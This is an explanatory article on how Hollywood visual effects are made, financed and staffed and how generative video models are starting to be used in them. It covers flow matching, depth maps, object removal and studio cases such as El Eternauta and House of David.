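# Generative video in Hollywood visual effects and the labour dispute over it

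## How visual effects are made, paid for and staffed

Visual effects (VFX) are images that artists create or alter by computer after filming. Special effects are a separate craft that crews produce physically on set, with pyrotechnics, miniatures or prosthetics. Most feature films and many television dramas now contain visual effects, and much of the work is repair that viewers aren't meant to notice, such as removing a modern street sign from a period drama. Hollywood studios have begun to make some of these images with generative video models, AI systems that produce moving pictures from text, still images or existing footage. Netflix said in July 2026 that roughly 300 of its titles that year had involved generative AI, mostly in post-production, the stage after filming. Studios, effects companies and unions disagree about how far the change will go, how much money it saves and what will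 happen to the people who do the work now.

### From plan to finished shot

Suppose a scene calls for an actor to stand in front of a collapsing building. Before filming, artists make a previsualisation ("previs"), a rough moving version of the shot built from simple 3D models. The director uses it to choose the camera angle and timing, and the effects company uses it to estimate the price. The crew then films the actor, perhaps on a partial set or an empty lot. Effects artists call this footage the plate. The crew also collects technical data during the shoot. *Complete VFX Pipeline Breakdown (Previs to Compositing)*, a guide from the effects company Pixune, lists tracking markers, lighting references and lens information, which artists later need to match the digital building to the real camera.

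Tracking comes next. Software uses the movement of fixed points in the plate to work out how the real camera moved, and an artist corrects the result until a virtual camera repeats the move. If the match is slightly off, the building slides about behind the actor. Artists also have to separate the actor from the original background. A green screen makes this fairly quick, because software can remove a single colour, a technique called keying. Without one, an artist has to rotoscope the actor, which means tracing the outline frame by frame. A five-second shot at 24 frames a second has 120 frames, and the outline changes with every movement of hair or sleeve.

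Other artists meanwhile model the building in 3D and give its surfaces colour and texture. They model the inside too, because the collapse will expose floors and beams. Specialists then simulate the collapse by setting how strong the materials are and where the structure fails, and software calculates how the pieces break, fall and throw up dust. They rarely keep the first attempt. Lighting artists place virtual lights to match the daylight on the actor, and a bank of computers renders the scene, calculating the image for each frame. In the last step, compositing, an artist combines the plate, the building and the dust into one image, puts some of the dust in front of the actor, and matches colour and film grain. Once the director and studio approve it, it is a "final pixel" image, meaning one that appears in the released film.

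Which step takes the most labour depends on the shot. Simulation and compositing would probably take much of the skilled time on the collapse. In everyday work, rotoscoping and paint (erasing wires, signs and other unwanted objects) have the worst reputation. Foundry's *Roto++*, a research summary from a maker of effects software, describes rotoscoping as demanding and labour-intensive, often requiring accuracy finer than one pixel. The trade magazine VFX Voice lists roto and paint among the labour-intensive jobs that Indian companies do for foreign clients. Rendering is also slow, but it takes up computer time rather than artists' time. Wages are an effects company's largest expense, and the first place to look for savings, because equipment has become much cheaper. Equipment for one artist once cost tens of thousands of dollars, but had fallen to about a tenth of that by the time of *The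 State of the Global Visual Effects Industry 2013*, a white paper from the Visual Effects Society, the profession's honorary society.

### Vendors and fixed bids

Studios hand most visual effects work to VFX vendors, companies that make effects shots for an agreed price. A large film may use several at once, partly to protect the schedule if one fails. In VFX Voice's *Catching a Ride on the VFX Vendor-Go-Round* (2024), Kathy Chasen-Hay, who runs visual effects at Skydance Productions, said her team starts the hiring process by breaking the script down into effects shots, typically before a director is on board, and sending the breakdown to four or five vendors it trusts. The production also has its own client-side VFX crew, with a supervisor responsible for how the shots look, a producer who manages the budget and schedule, and coordinators and data staff who work under them.

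Visual effects vendors traditionally bid a fixed price for a defined set of shots. The practice dates from the early 1980s, when techniques and expectations were both much narrower. The Visual Effects Society found that a fixed bid still supports a reasonable margin if the work is predictable and there is enough of it for errors to average out. Changes to the work can erase that margin. For example, a vendor might bid $100,000 for a group of shots, expecting to spend $95,000. If the director then asks for changes that add 10% to the cost, the vendor spends $104,500 and loses $4,500 instead of making $5,000.

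When a job grows, the vendor can send a change order demanding more money, but many vendors told the Visual Effects Society that they did not dare. Six studios commissioned most of the work at the time, and vendors gave examples of studios that had pulled jobs from companies that complained. On the studio side, Chasen-Hay's questions for judging a vendor's record include "Did we get change-ordered to death?" One client interviewed by the society argued that a vendor with a clear specification has only itself to blame if it fails to enforce the contract, but specifications are often unclear. One vendor had priced a job on background footage from a single camera, then received footage from several and had to stitch it together. It struggled to charge for the difference because nobody had defined "plate" in writing. Govaere, in *VFX Has Grown Up. The Business Model Has Not*, adds that even a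 well-written change order is of little use to a vendor that fears losing its next contract.

Some vendors think this picture is out of date. In VFX Voice's *Doing the Bidding of Visual Effects*, from around 2020, Duncan McWilliam of the vendor Outpost VFX recalled the era of "buyout" bids, when a company that agreed to make *Life of Pi* for £10 million and spent £14 million had to cover the difference itself. His figures were only an illustration, though Rhythm & Hues, a vendor on that film, did file for bankruptcy days before winning an Oscar for it, as Turney recounts. McWilliam said vendors now rebid constantly as the job changes. This moves some of the risk back to the client, but Meg Guidon of the vendor Freefolk pointed out in the same article that bids go through several rounds of unpaid work and the job may still go to someone else.

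Fiona Walkinshaw of Framestore, a large London vendor, says in *The Art and Business of VFX for TV and Streaming* (Hogg, 2020) that television shots go through fewer revisions than film shots because there is no time for more. The 2013 white paper covered only feature films, where open-ended revision is most common, so its account probably fits television less well. Competition reduces margins in both film and television. The Visual Effects Society found that vendors sometimes take work below cost to keep their staff busy, and that clients then expect the lower price next time.

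### Tax credits and wages

The price of visual effects can depend on where the vendor does the work. Effects artists do not need to be near the set, and the *Call for evidence on the UK visual effects sector* (2023) from HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, records the industry's view that effects are the most "portable" part of a production budget. Governments compete for the work with tax credits or rebates that return part of what a production spends locally. In 2013 the Visual Effects Society put the usual range at 20 to 60 per cent. Studios had come to rely on the money so much that they told vendors which region to work in. Vendors opened branches there, and artists moved to follow the jobs.

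A cap in Britain's tax credit pushed effects work out of the country. Producers could claim relief on at most 80 per cent of a production's core costs. A producer who had already spent that share on filming in Britain got no further relief for effects done there, but could collect a credit by sending them abroad. Respondents to the Treasury unanimously said this happened, according to HM Treasury's *Consultation on additional tax relief for visual effects* (2024), though many of them stood to gain from a change. The Treasury's own analysis found that relatively few productions came close to the cap, and that those were more likely to be the expensive ones. Expensive productions also use more effects, so the cap could still have moved a lot of work abroad.

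The UK government raised the tax credit for visual effects from 34 to 39 per cent and removed the cap that had limited it to four-fifths of the cost. Both changes apply to spending from 1 January 2025, under the terms in *Additional tax relief for visual effects (VFX)* (2024). KPMG calculates that the after-tax value of the relief rose from 20.4 to 29.25 per cent of UK effects spending. The earlier figure is the old credit's after-tax rate of 25.5 per cent applied to four-fifths of the cost.

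Quebec, by contrast, reduced its support. It had offered film studios an uncapped credit on effects contracts since 1998, but from 31 May 2024 it counted only 65 per cent of a contract's cost, Global News (2024) reported. Within weeks of the announcement, according to the same report, the vendor Cinesite lost three contracts worth a third of its annual budget. The 2023 Hollywood strikes had also reduced the supply of work, so the cap may not explain every loss in the province. But buyers do describe taking incentives into account when they choose where to send work. Cynthia Kanner of HBO told Hogg that when a show ended up with more effects than planned, she moved the extra shots to a place with incentives to bring the cost down.

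Lower wages also draw work abroad. The Visual Effects Society reported in 2013 that labour in India and China cost much less than even subsidised labour elsewhere, and that companies there were moving from simple jobs to harder ones. Walkinshaw told VFX Voice that Framestore combined subsidies with low wages by splitting up a show. Some of the work might go to Montreal for a 40 per cent rebate, some to the UK for 25 per cent and some to India, which lowered the overall price. For the collapse shot, a vendor could rotoscope the actor in Mumbai, simulate the building in Montreal and composite the result in London.

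### Employers and unions

The major studios and streamers bargain jointly with American unions through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP). The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents screenwriters, SAG-AFTRA represents actors, and the Directors Guild of America represents directors and their assistants. Most other crew work "below the line", the industry's term for everyone except writers, directors, producers and lead actors. Their main union is IATSE, which has over 170,000 members in the US and Canada, including camera, sound, costume and lighting crew. Its Hollywood locals work under a contract called the Basic Agreement. Hannan (2026) expects the next negotiations in 2027, in *AI & the Film Industry*. The Animation Guild, an IATSE local, represents people who make animated films and series, often with the same software and skills as effects artists.

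Most effects artists have no union, according to *The Limits of Disruption*, a study of AI and effects labour by Narayan, Nairn and colleagues. The exceptions are recent. Govaere reports that effects workers at Marvel and Disney and on the *Avatar* films ratified their first IATSE contracts in May 2025. Workers at effects vendors are harder to organise because studios can move the work. The Visual Effects Society recognised in 2013 that a union could win overtime pay and health cover that follows an artist from job to job, but that if it raised costs in one city, studios could send the shots to another.

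Writers and actors went on strike against the studios in 2023 over pay, residuals (payments when a streaming service reuses their work) and the use of generative AI. The writers' strike lasted 148 days, as Coyle (2023) reported for the Associated Press. Both strikes ended in contracts that included some of the first terms on generative AI that Hollywood's unions had negotiated.

### Older machine learning and generative video

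The writers' contract excludes "'traditional AI' technologies such as those used in CGI and VFX" from its definition of generative AI, according to the clause reproduced in *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers’ Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023). (CGI is computer-generated imagery.) The exclusion reflects existing practice, since effects companies have used machine learning, software that learns patterns from examples, for decades. Narayan and colleagues list denoising, rotoscoping and object removal among its uses.

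Denoising saves rendering time. A renderer builds a picture by following sample rays of light through the scene, and with too few samples the picture comes out speckled. A denoiser, trained on speckled and clean versions of the same images, estimates the clean picture from the speckled one, so the renderer can stop early. Narayan and colleagues cite research in which studios' denoisers cut render times significantly without loss of quality. Tracking and rotoscoping tools also save time. Foundry's *SmartRoto*, an account of a project with the vendor DNEG, describes a tool in which the artist draws an outline on a few frames and the software predicts it on the frames between. Ben Kent, who led the research at Foundry, said that saving even 25 per cent of an artist's time would be "really valuable". De-ageing is more ambitious. A Netflix executive told Hogg that the vendor ILM made the lead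 actors in *The Irishman* (2019) look decades younger with new methods of facial capture and deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered networks.

All of these tools work on something an artist or actor has already supplied: a render, an outline or a filmed performance. A generative video model can create the content itself, using patterns from its training footage. It can produce a collapsing building, for example, without a 3D model, simulation or separate render. Narayan and colleagues stress that effects pipelines depend on determinism (the same inputs always give the same output), because many artists, often at several companies, revise one shot over a long schedule. If the software includes randomness, a request for slightly more dust may also change the building.

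The two kinds of tool overlap in places. Software that removes a lamp post also has to generate an image of the wall behind it, and Narayan and colleagues count *The Irishman* among films with generative techniques, although the work predates current video models. The same difficulty arose in Britain in March 2024, when HM Treasury planned to exclude generative AI costs from the new effects credit. It argued that such images involve no live-action filming and that effects companies were not using the technology. Companies replied that they could not easily separate generative from other AI costs, and the government dropped the exclusion, according to the tax advisers Ross Martin. The final rules define effects work as using computer technology "to create or alter images", and a production can claim the 39 per cent credit on AI costs in the effects process if the work takes place in the UK.

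## How a video model produces a usable effects shot

A generative video model turns random noise into moving pictures in a few dozen steps. At each step, a neural network estimates how to change the noise so that it looks more like real footage. The video has no underlying 3D scene, so an artist who dislikes one wall can't select and move it, as they could in a simulation of a collapsing building. Artists control the picture through what they give the model, such as a sentence, a still, filmed footage or a map of how far things are from the camera. Much of the difficulty in using these models for film work is getting precise control through these indirect means.

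### Compressing the video

Raw video is too large for the network to process directly. Five seconds of 1920×1080 video at 24 frames a second contains 249 million pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. Developers therefore first train a separate network, an autoencoder, to compress video into a much smaller grid of numbers and rebuild the video from it. They call this grid a latent representation, or latent.

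*Wan* (2025), the technical report on an open video model from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a typical design. Wan's autoencoder shrinks width and height eightfold and the number of frames fourfold, and keeps 16 numbers at each point of the smaller grid. This reduces the five-second shot from 746 million numbers to about 15.6 million, arranged as 30 time steps of 240 by 135 points, and some fine detail is permanently lost. The report illustrates the quality of the rebuilt video with hair, faces and lettering, where blurring is easy to see.

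The main network, a transformer, works on units called tokens. Wan makes each token from a 2×2 patch of grid points, so the 240 points across give 120 patches, and the 135 points down, padded to 136, give 68. The whole shot comes to 30 × 68 × 120 = 244,800 tokens. Real counts differ slightly because Wan compresses the first frame by itself and the rest in groups of four. *Which Pretraining Paradigm Better Serves Spatial Intelligence?* (2026) gives the example of an 81-frame clip, which becomes 21 time steps.

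The number of tokens matters because of attention, the operation that relates one part of the shot to another. With full attention, the network compares every token with every other, which helps it keep a wall the same colour throughout the shot. For 245,000 tokens, that means about 60 billion comparisons in each layer of the network at every step. Doubling the length of the shot doubles the tokens and quadruples the comparisons. Doubling the width and height quadruples the tokens, which requires about 16 times as many comparisons.

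At 3840×2160, the usual "4K" size for television, the same five seconds would have 972,000 tokens. At one million tokens, *Wan* reports, attention can take up to 95 per cent of training time, and the intermediate results for a single clip can fill more than eight terabytes of memory. Developers therefore train on short, low-resolution clips. Wan's main training ended with five-second clips at 720p, which has less than half the pixels of the HD example.

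Researchers have found ways to skip comparisons that make little difference. *Compact Attention* (2025) skipped about 62 per cent of the attention computation in HunyuanVideo, another open model, and its sample frames kept the faces and backgrounds of the full version. Even if the method could skip the same share at 4K, attention would still take about six times as much computation as full attention does at HD.

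### Learning to remove noise

Most recent video models learn by a method called flow matching, a close relative of the diffusion method that earlier ones used. Training starts with the latent of a real clip, x₁, and a grid of random noise of the same size, x₀. The software picks a number t between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

xₜ = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the clean clip. As t rises, the mixture moves in a straight line from one to the other, always in the direction x₁ − x₀, which researchers call the velocity. The network sees only the mixture and has to predict the velocity. Its training objective, as *Wan* gives it, is to make this quantity as small as possible:

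L(θ) = E ‖u(xₜ, c, t; θ) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

Here u is the network's prediction, θ stands for its adjustable weights, and c is the clip's caption in numerical form. The double bars with the small 2 sum the squared error over every number in the latent. E is the average over many clips, noise samples and values of t.

Suppose one number in the grid has a clean value of 0.8 and a noise value of −0.4, and t is 0.25. The mixture is then −0.1 and the correct velocity is 1.2. Moving the remaining three-quarters of the way adds 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.9, which brings −0.1 to the clean value of 0.8. A network that predicts the velocity therefore also predicts the clean clip. In *Self-Refining Video Sampling*, Jang, Ki and colleagues (2026) rewrite the objective in this form and show that it amounts to training one denoiser for every level of noise.

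To make a new clip, the software starts with fresh noise at t = 0, uses the network to predict a velocity, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats. One large step would work poorly because pure noise is compatible with every possible clip of a collapsing building, so the network's best first prediction is something like a blurred average of them all. Each small step narrows the possibilities. In tests by Jang and colleagues, the standard setting for Wan 2.2 runs the network 40 times. The second half of the autoencoder then turns the finished latent into frames.

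The first few steps largely settle the motion, and later ones fill in detail. If a building starts to fall the wrong way, more steps at the end won't correct it. Jang and colleagues tried to fix the motion during the early steps. Their method predicts the clean clip, adds noise back to the same level and predicts again, two or three times over. They had 20 people compare results on 30 difficult videos. With ties counted as half a vote each, the viewers preferred the refined motion to standard Wan 2.2 about 74 per cent of the time. The method increased computing time by half. Doubling the number of steps instead didn't help, as viewers preferred the refined motion to that version by the same margin.

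In one of the failures, a gymnast on a pommel horse grew extra arms. Jang and colleagues write that current generators "still struggle to model complex physical dynamics", and a collapsing building involves such dynamics. Albergotti (2026), in *Hollywood shouldn't fear AI*, a column for the news site Semafor, describes the process as guessing at the physics from a very large stock of real footage. A guess may be good enough for effects work, since a collapse only has to convince an audience. But when the guess is wrong, the artist has no setting for the strength of the concrete to adjust.

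### Words, pictures and depth maps

The caption c in the training objective is also how a user gives instructions. A language model converts the prompt into a list of numbers, which the video network uses in every layer. Developers keep improving this part. *LTX-2* (HaCohen, Brazowski and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model from the software company Lightricks that draws on every layer of a 12-billion-parameter language model, because different layers capture different aspects of a sentence. The researchers found that this mattered for complicated prompts and especially for speech, which LTX-2 generates along with the picture. Earlier open models were silent, but this mattered little to effects companies because they don't deliver sound.

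Many systems also strengthen the prompt's influence with a technique called classifier-free guidance. They run the network once with the prompt and once without it, then amplify the difference between the two results. Too much guidance spoils the picture. When Jang and colleagues applied it repeatedly, static backgrounds became over-saturated or lost detail.

A text prompt leaves much of a shot undefined, even if the model follows every word. "The building collapses behind him" doesn't specify where the building stands in the frame, how large it is or which floor breaks first. A still image can set the look of the first frame, and a depth map can set the layout throughout the shot. A depth map is a greyscale video in which brightness represents distance from the camera. It specifies where the actor is standing, where the new wall should go, and how both should shift as the camera moves.

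Simulation software already has the distance to every object in a scene, but in filmed footage those distances must be estimated. Netflix has paid for research on this through Eyeline, the effects and research company it owns. *FlashDepth* (Chou, Xian and colleagues, 2025) starts with an existing model that estimates depth from a single photograph. When that model is applied to video one frame at a time, its estimates flicker because each frame gets its own scale, so the same wall may seem to jump back and forth. *FlashDepth* adds a small network that carries information forward from earlier frames to keep the scale steady. It also splits the work between two versions of the model. A light version processes the full 2044×1148 picture, which preserves sharp edges, while a heavier, more accurate version processes a reduced copy and passes its results to the light one. Together they process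 24 frames a second on one Nvidia A100 processor, which is as fast as the film plays.

Chou and colleagues tested FlashDepth on five collections of images and video with known depths. Two of these were detailed enough to measure edges, on a scale where 1 means the estimated edges match the real ones perfectly. FlashDepth scored 0.109 and 0.185, about twice as high as Video Depth Anything, a rival that runs at the same speed on a smaller picture. The rival was better at judging distances overall. Sharp edges matter in effects work because a soft edge in the depth map can leave a halo of old background around an actor's hair. But both of FlashDepth's scores are far from 1, and Chou and colleagues name leftover flicker as its main limitation. Eyeline still uses FlashDepth, and the researchers thank staff who helped build it into the company's effects pipeline.

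Kevin Baillie, Eyeline's head of studio, says most of the skill lies in this preparation. In TheWrap's 2025 article *Inside Netflix’s Bid to Supercharge Faster, More Efficient VFX Through Virtual Production*, he said the company was using commercial video models under licence, and compared them to supermarket products in a gourmet kitchen. He said Eyeline stood out for its method of measuring out the ingredients, which had taken a couple of years to develop.

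### Changing footage that already exists

The best-known use of these systems is text-to-video, where the model makes a whole shot from a prompt. Effects artists, however, usually start from a plate, the footage shot for the scene. It contains the actor's performance, the camera move and the lighting, which the director has chosen and may have spent a day getting right. A model that replaces them makes the job harder. In video-to-video work, the model changes part of the plate and should leave the rest as it was.

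To alter a plate, the software can add noise to the plate's latent only part of the way, say to t = 0.4, and then remove the noise under a new prompt. This keeps the broad layout but changes the surfaces. Alternatively, the software can start from pure noise and give the network the clean plate as an extra input at every step, often with a mask that marks where changes may happen.

At a conference in Turin in October 2026, Eyeline vice-president Mohsen Mousavi described how the company normally uses AI. According to Фильм Про's Russian news report on the talk, *«Не просто жмём кнопки»*, Eyeline uses it to change locations, rearrange crowds, and alter the lighting or even the camera position after the actor has finished the scene, rather than to generate shots from scratch from a text prompt.

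Removing an object is the simplest kind of change to describe, but it can still go badly wrong. If an editor deletes the three middle dominoes from a video of a falling line, an ordinary removal tool fills the gap with plausible background, but the dominoes beyond it still fall with nothing to push them. *VOID* (Motamed, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built by a team mostly at Netflix, that tries to show what would have happened if the object had never been there.

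The team needed pairs of videos that were identical except for one object and its effects on the scene, which nobody can film. They made about 1,900 pairs in a physics simulator by running a scene of colliding objects, deleting one, and running it again from the same starting conditions. Another 4,500 or so came from motion-capture recordings of people handling things, rendered with and without the person. They used the pairs to retrain an existing video model of about five billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

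To use VOID, an artist clicks on the object to remove. A second AI model, which can interpret images, lists what else the removal would affect and marks roughly where those things would end up. The resulting mask has four values: remove, change, keep, and a fourth for places where the first two overlap. For example, if the artist removes a child who is catching a ball, the ball has to fall through the space where the child's chest was, so the software must both erase that area and draw something new in it.

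The first version of the clip usually gets the motion about right, but moving objects tend to bend or stretch. When they do, VOID runs a second time, starting from noise shifted to follow the motion in the first version. This helps an object such as a falling guitar keep its shape.

Motamed and colleagues tested VOID on 75 real videos. They showed 25 people five videos each, with results from seven systems in random order, and asked them to pick the most realistic result for each video. VOID won 64.8 per cent of the 125 choices. Aleph, a commercial editing model from the AI company Runway, came second with 18.4 per cent, even though it was given a written description of what should happen after the removal. The lead is too large for the small sample to explain. But the developers chose test videos with the sort of physical interaction that VOID is designed for, and the test didn't measure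 whether the winning clips were good enough for a film. The developers also say that VOID's clips last only a few seconds, that the resolution could be better, and that unusual camera angles and close-ups cause problems.

Relighting is harder to confine, because new light changes nearly every pixel of the actor. The software has to separate the color and texture of a jacket's cloth from the light falling on it, then replace only the light. A diffusion model's estimate of the cloth includes some random variation, which appears as flicker when the frames play. *Yesnt* (2025) concluded that such models were not ready on their own for compositing actors from a capture stage, because they performed poorly on longer sequences. Its hybrid method combines many estimates of the materials and smooths the result along the motion in the picture. This reduced flicker in tests on real and synthetic recordings,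 and the paper suggests that constraints of this kind stabilize relighting more than a bigger model would.

A year later, Mousavi described actors performing on sparse sets under flat light, with Eyeline adding the surroundings and reflections afterwards. The company also records performances in three dimensions. In its demonstrations, it moved a scene shot without a green screen entirely to another location.

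### What a studio needs from the result

Mousavi estimated that generative models can do 60 to 70 per cent of the job. He said the remaining 30 per cent is what counts in film, and that it includes stable images (such as faces that don't drift), sufficient resolution and full creative control. Фильм Про doesn't report how he arrived at the figure, and it shouldn't be read as a share of labour saved, since the last part of a shot can take the longest. His estimate does fit with earlier research by Narayan and colleagues, who interviewed 12 effects practitioners and analysed 26 news articles from the first half of 2025. They found that public debate often overstated how far AI had entered final-pixel work. Some of the technical obstacles have shrunk since then.

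Resolution has improved more for tools that analyse footage than for models that generate it. FlashDepth works at slightly above HD resolution, and CorridorKey, an open-source AI tool for green-screen keying, can process 4K footage, according to No Film School's *Will This Open-Source AI Tool Change How VFX Keying Is Done?*. A generator has to either handle the sixteenfold increase in attention computation or make a smaller picture and enlarge it. Enlarging adds invented detail, such as the bricks in a wall, which must stay the same from frame to frame or the wall will shimmer.

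Colour depth was a more basic problem. Most video models learn from and produce 8-bit video, which has 256 levels for each colour. That is enough for a finished picture on an ordinary screen. But a colourist may want to darken a shot by several stops, and if the sky is already at the top level, it turns into a flat grey patch with no clouds. Effects artists avoid this by working in EXR, a file format that stores each colour value as a 16- or 32-bit floating-point number and can record brightness far beyond what a screen shows.

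Two methods from 2026 avoid the 8-bit limit without training a new model from scratch. *HDR Video Generation via Latent Alignment with Logarithmic Encoding* (2026) compresses high-dynamic-range video onto a logarithmic scale, much as digital film cameras do, so that it fits the latent space an ordinary model already uses. A small add-on, trained on only 300 synthetic pairs of clips, then converts 8-bit video to the wider range, and the method saves the result as 16-bit EXR files. On footage from ARRI cinema cameras, it beat earlier methods by 5.5 decibels, equivalent to cutting the mean squared error by more than two-thirds on a scale adjusted for human vision.

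*Generating HDR Video from SDR Video* (2026) adapts a technique from photography, generating the same clip at several exposures, some dark enough to show the sky and some bright enough to show the shadows. Training needed fewer than 30 high-dynamic-range videos. Both methods invent highlight detail missing from the 8-bit picture, so the clouds look plausible but may not match those over the set that day. In a shot built on a plate, the result can be less accurate than the original footage, because the camera recorded the real sky. The second paper still calls models that produce the full range directly "a present need".

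Compositors also want separate layers, each with a matte (a greyscale image that marks how opaque every pixel is), so they can thin the dust without touching the rest. A video model normally produces one flat picture. Generative Omnimatte, the system whose weights VOID builds on, splits a video into layers that keep each object together with its shadow and reflection. It doesn't separate objects that physically push or break one another, such as a falling floor and the one it hits. CorridorKey produces good mattes even for difficult details, but it needs a green screen and a rough outline to start from. An artist can instead generate the dust alone against a plain background and key it like filmed dust, but this loses the light that the dust and the building would have cast on each other.

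A video model has no persistent 3D scene to keep one shot consistent with the next. An effects company that simulates the collapse can film the same digital building from ten virtual cameras, and the balcony will be on the same corner every time. A video model starts every shot from new noise. Reference images help with whatever they show, but if they don't show the back of the building, the model has to invent it and may invent it differently in the next shot. Capturing the scene in three dimensions, as Eyeline does with its performers, avoids the problem for anything that was in front of the cameras. For a building that never existed, the obvious substitute is a simple 3D model and its depth maps, which fix the building's shape but not every surface detail.

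The last requirement is determinism, so that a small correction doesn't change the rest of the shot. A model can usually repeat a clip exactly if the noise, prompt and settings stay the same. The effects of changing the prompt are harder to control. The prompt influences every token, and every token influences the others, so a few changed words can alter the whole picture.

Masks are the best available way to keep a model from changing the rest of the picture. Motamed and colleagues retrained VOID with a crude mask that let it change anything in the frame, then scored the results with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The score for preserving unaffected areas fell from 4.88 to 4.22 out of 5, and the score for backgrounds and visual errors fell from 4.10 to 3.04. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave lower scores for preservation, with 4.41 for the full VOID system and 3.75 for Runway's model. Even a perfect mask wouldn't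 keep the rest of the picture identical, because the autoencoder rebuilds every pixel from a compressed version of the video. On synthetic clips with a known correct answer, VOID was typically off by about 7 brightness levels out of 255 and Runway's model by about 12, though these figures include the areas that were supposed to change.

A compositor can deal with part of this by hand, cutting the altered area out of the model's clip and laying it over the original plate so that everything outside the cut stays unchanged. This works for removing a lamp post, but not for relighting or for a cloud of dust that drifts across the whole frame.

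Water has the same problem and is harder to direct. Mousavi said generative models handle it unpredictably, and that effects artists often have to break the physics of a liquid on purpose to get the shape a director wants. Eyeline is trying to build a generative system that lets artists set viscosity, speed and foam at chosen moments in the shot without disrupting the rest of the simulation. Conventional fluid software already has such controls.

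## What the studios have put on screen

The first effects shots that Netflix acknowledged making with generative AI show a building collapsing in Buenos Aires, in its 2025 Argentine science-fiction series *El Eternauta*. Since then Netflix, Amazon and the independent director Jon Erwin have described other such shots, including football crowds, biblical battles and an icy river. Almost every figure for these shots comes from someone who commissioned or made them, or from a company that sells the tools.

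### The collapse in *El Eternauta*

The makers of *El Eternauta* had ten days left to finish the project and had already committed the budget elsewhere when they looked for a way to create the collapse. TheWrap reported that they turned to two companies Netflix owned, the effects vendor Scanline and the research and virtual production unit Eyeline Studios. Netflix has since merged the two under the Eyeline name. The rest of the series was a large and fairly conventional production. The crew used more than 35 real locations in Buenos Aires and more than 25 virtual production stages, where actors typically perform in front of screens that show the background.

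Ted Sarandos, Netflix's co-chief executive, said in July 2025 that the team had finished the collapse sequence ten times faster than it could have with traditional effects tools, according to Film Stories' *Netflix has used generative AI in around 300 of its films* (2026). Kevin Baillie, a Netflix executive at Eyeline, told TheWrap that the traditional version would have cost about ten times as much. Neither gave the number of days or dollars behind his ratio. Baillie said Eyeline had "budgeted" the traditional version, so he was comparing a finished job with an estimate. If the AI work filled all ten remaining days, the traditional schedule would have been about 100 days by Sarandos's ratio, which is believable for a large destruction sequence.

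Baillie said there were "three big ones" among the commercial video models that Eyeline could license, and that his team had tested most of them. Netflix wouldn't name its suppliers, but Bloomberg had reported that it was testing tools from Runway, which declined to comment. VFX Voice described the generative work on the series as "highly guided by artists", which fits Baillie's emphasis on preparing the material that goes into a model. The two executives didn't say how many shots the sequence contains or how much of each frame the model supplied.

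TheWrap called *El Eternauta* the first Netflix title to use generative AI, but Film Stories lists two earlier Netflix documentaries that used AI, *What Jennifer Did* and *Dirty Pop: The Boyband Scam*. *El Eternauta* may therefore be the first only for visual effects.

### Crowds and battles at Netflix

A year later, Netflix's *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) named three more productions: *Brasil 70: A Saga do Tri* from Brazil, *Glory* from India and *The American Experiment* from the United States. The company said they had used generative tools for "highly complex sequences", such as larger crowds, historical battles and establishing shots (wide views that open a scene and show where it takes place).

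*Brasil 70* recreates the 1970 World Cup. Filmmakers Pedro and Paulo Morelli wanted a shot that starts on the actor playing Pelé and tilts up to reveal a packed stadium. Productions usually fake such a crowd by filming a few hundred extras in one block of seats after another and combining the footage, or by filling the stands with digital people. A moving camera makes either method harder. Girish Balakrishnan, who leads creative innovation at Netflix, said such shots weren't feasible for the production until Eyeline combined photography, traditional effects and generative tools. Otherwise, he said, "these would just be shots that would have been cut".

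Balakrishnan's account comes from Runway's *Netflix and FutureCel Still Let the Story Be the Why* (2026), a write-up of a conversation that Runway's co-founder moderated at the company's own festival. Runway had an obvious interest in a flattering story, but it didn't claim that its model had made any of the crowd. Balakrishnan didn't give a shot count, price or schedule, or say how many of the spectators were real.

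Netflix disclosed even less about *Glory*, which Film Stories describes as a boxing series. The shareholder letter doesn't match the three kinds of sequence to the three titles. One guess is that a boxing series would have the most use for a bigger crowd.

On Netflix's July 2026 earnings call, Sarandos said the five-part documentary *The American Experiment* contained 17 minutes of "AI-enhanced footage", produced "twice as fast and at half the cost of previous options". The footage included historical battle sequences, according to The Economist's *Hollywood is entering its AI era*. *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Martin Sheen voices George Washington in the series and that modern politicians such as Kamala Harris also appear.

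Seventeen minutes is a lot of effects footage, about 200 shots if the average shot lasts five seconds. But "AI-enhanced" could describe a wholly generated battle or a filmed re-enactment with extra soldiers added in the distance. Sarandos didn't say how much there was of each or name the company that did the work.

He also did not define "previous options". For a documentary about the eighteenth century, these might include a staged re-enactment, conventional digital effects or a slow pan across a painting, which differ widely in price. Sarandos said in the same answer that AI had let the makers expand the series in ways that weren't feasible before, so some of the 17 minutes may have had no realistic alternative for comparison. Still, a halving of time and cost is a much more modest claim than the tenfold ratios for *El Eternauta*, and it covers far more than one emergency sequence.

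### *House of David* and *Young Washington*

Amazon's biblical drama *House of David* has the most detailed public count of AI shots. Erwin created the series, and his faith-based company, Wonder Project, produces it with Amazon MGM Studios. The first season premiered in February 2025, two months before *El Eternauta*. Erwin said the season had 73 AI shots, in remarks that Peter Chattaway reprinted in his newsletter, while the entertainment site mxdwn reports 72. *Amazon Prime Video uses AI to bring epic scenes to life*, an Allard School of Law class post about a video interview with Erwin, puts the season's total at 850 effects shots, so about 9 per cent of them used AI.

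The second season, which began in October 2025, had about five times as many. TheWrap's *‘House of David’ Showrunner Defends Using 5x More AI in Season 2* gives 350 to 400 AI-generated images, and the Miami Herald gives 400 shots. Neither gives the total number of effects shots, so it isn't clear whether AI's share also rose fivefold. In these counts, a shot in which a model generated an army also counts the same as one in which it extended a hillside.

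The sixth episode of the first season includes an origin story for Goliath, which would have needed heavy simulation work. According to *House of David Speeds Up VFX and Creates Photoreal Scenes*, a summary of a Runway case study, the team used Runway's tools to make an elaborate previsualisation, then raised the resolution of those shots to broadcast quality and combined them with traditional effects. Artists normally discard the previsualisation and rebuild the shots, but the team used some of it in the finished episode.

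According to the summary, the scene took a couple of weeks instead of four to five months. Runway advertises the saving as "5 months of post-production time", slightly more than the three and a half to four and a half months those figures give. Unless the rest of the season was waiting on this scene, finishing it early wouldn't have brought the whole season forward by as much.

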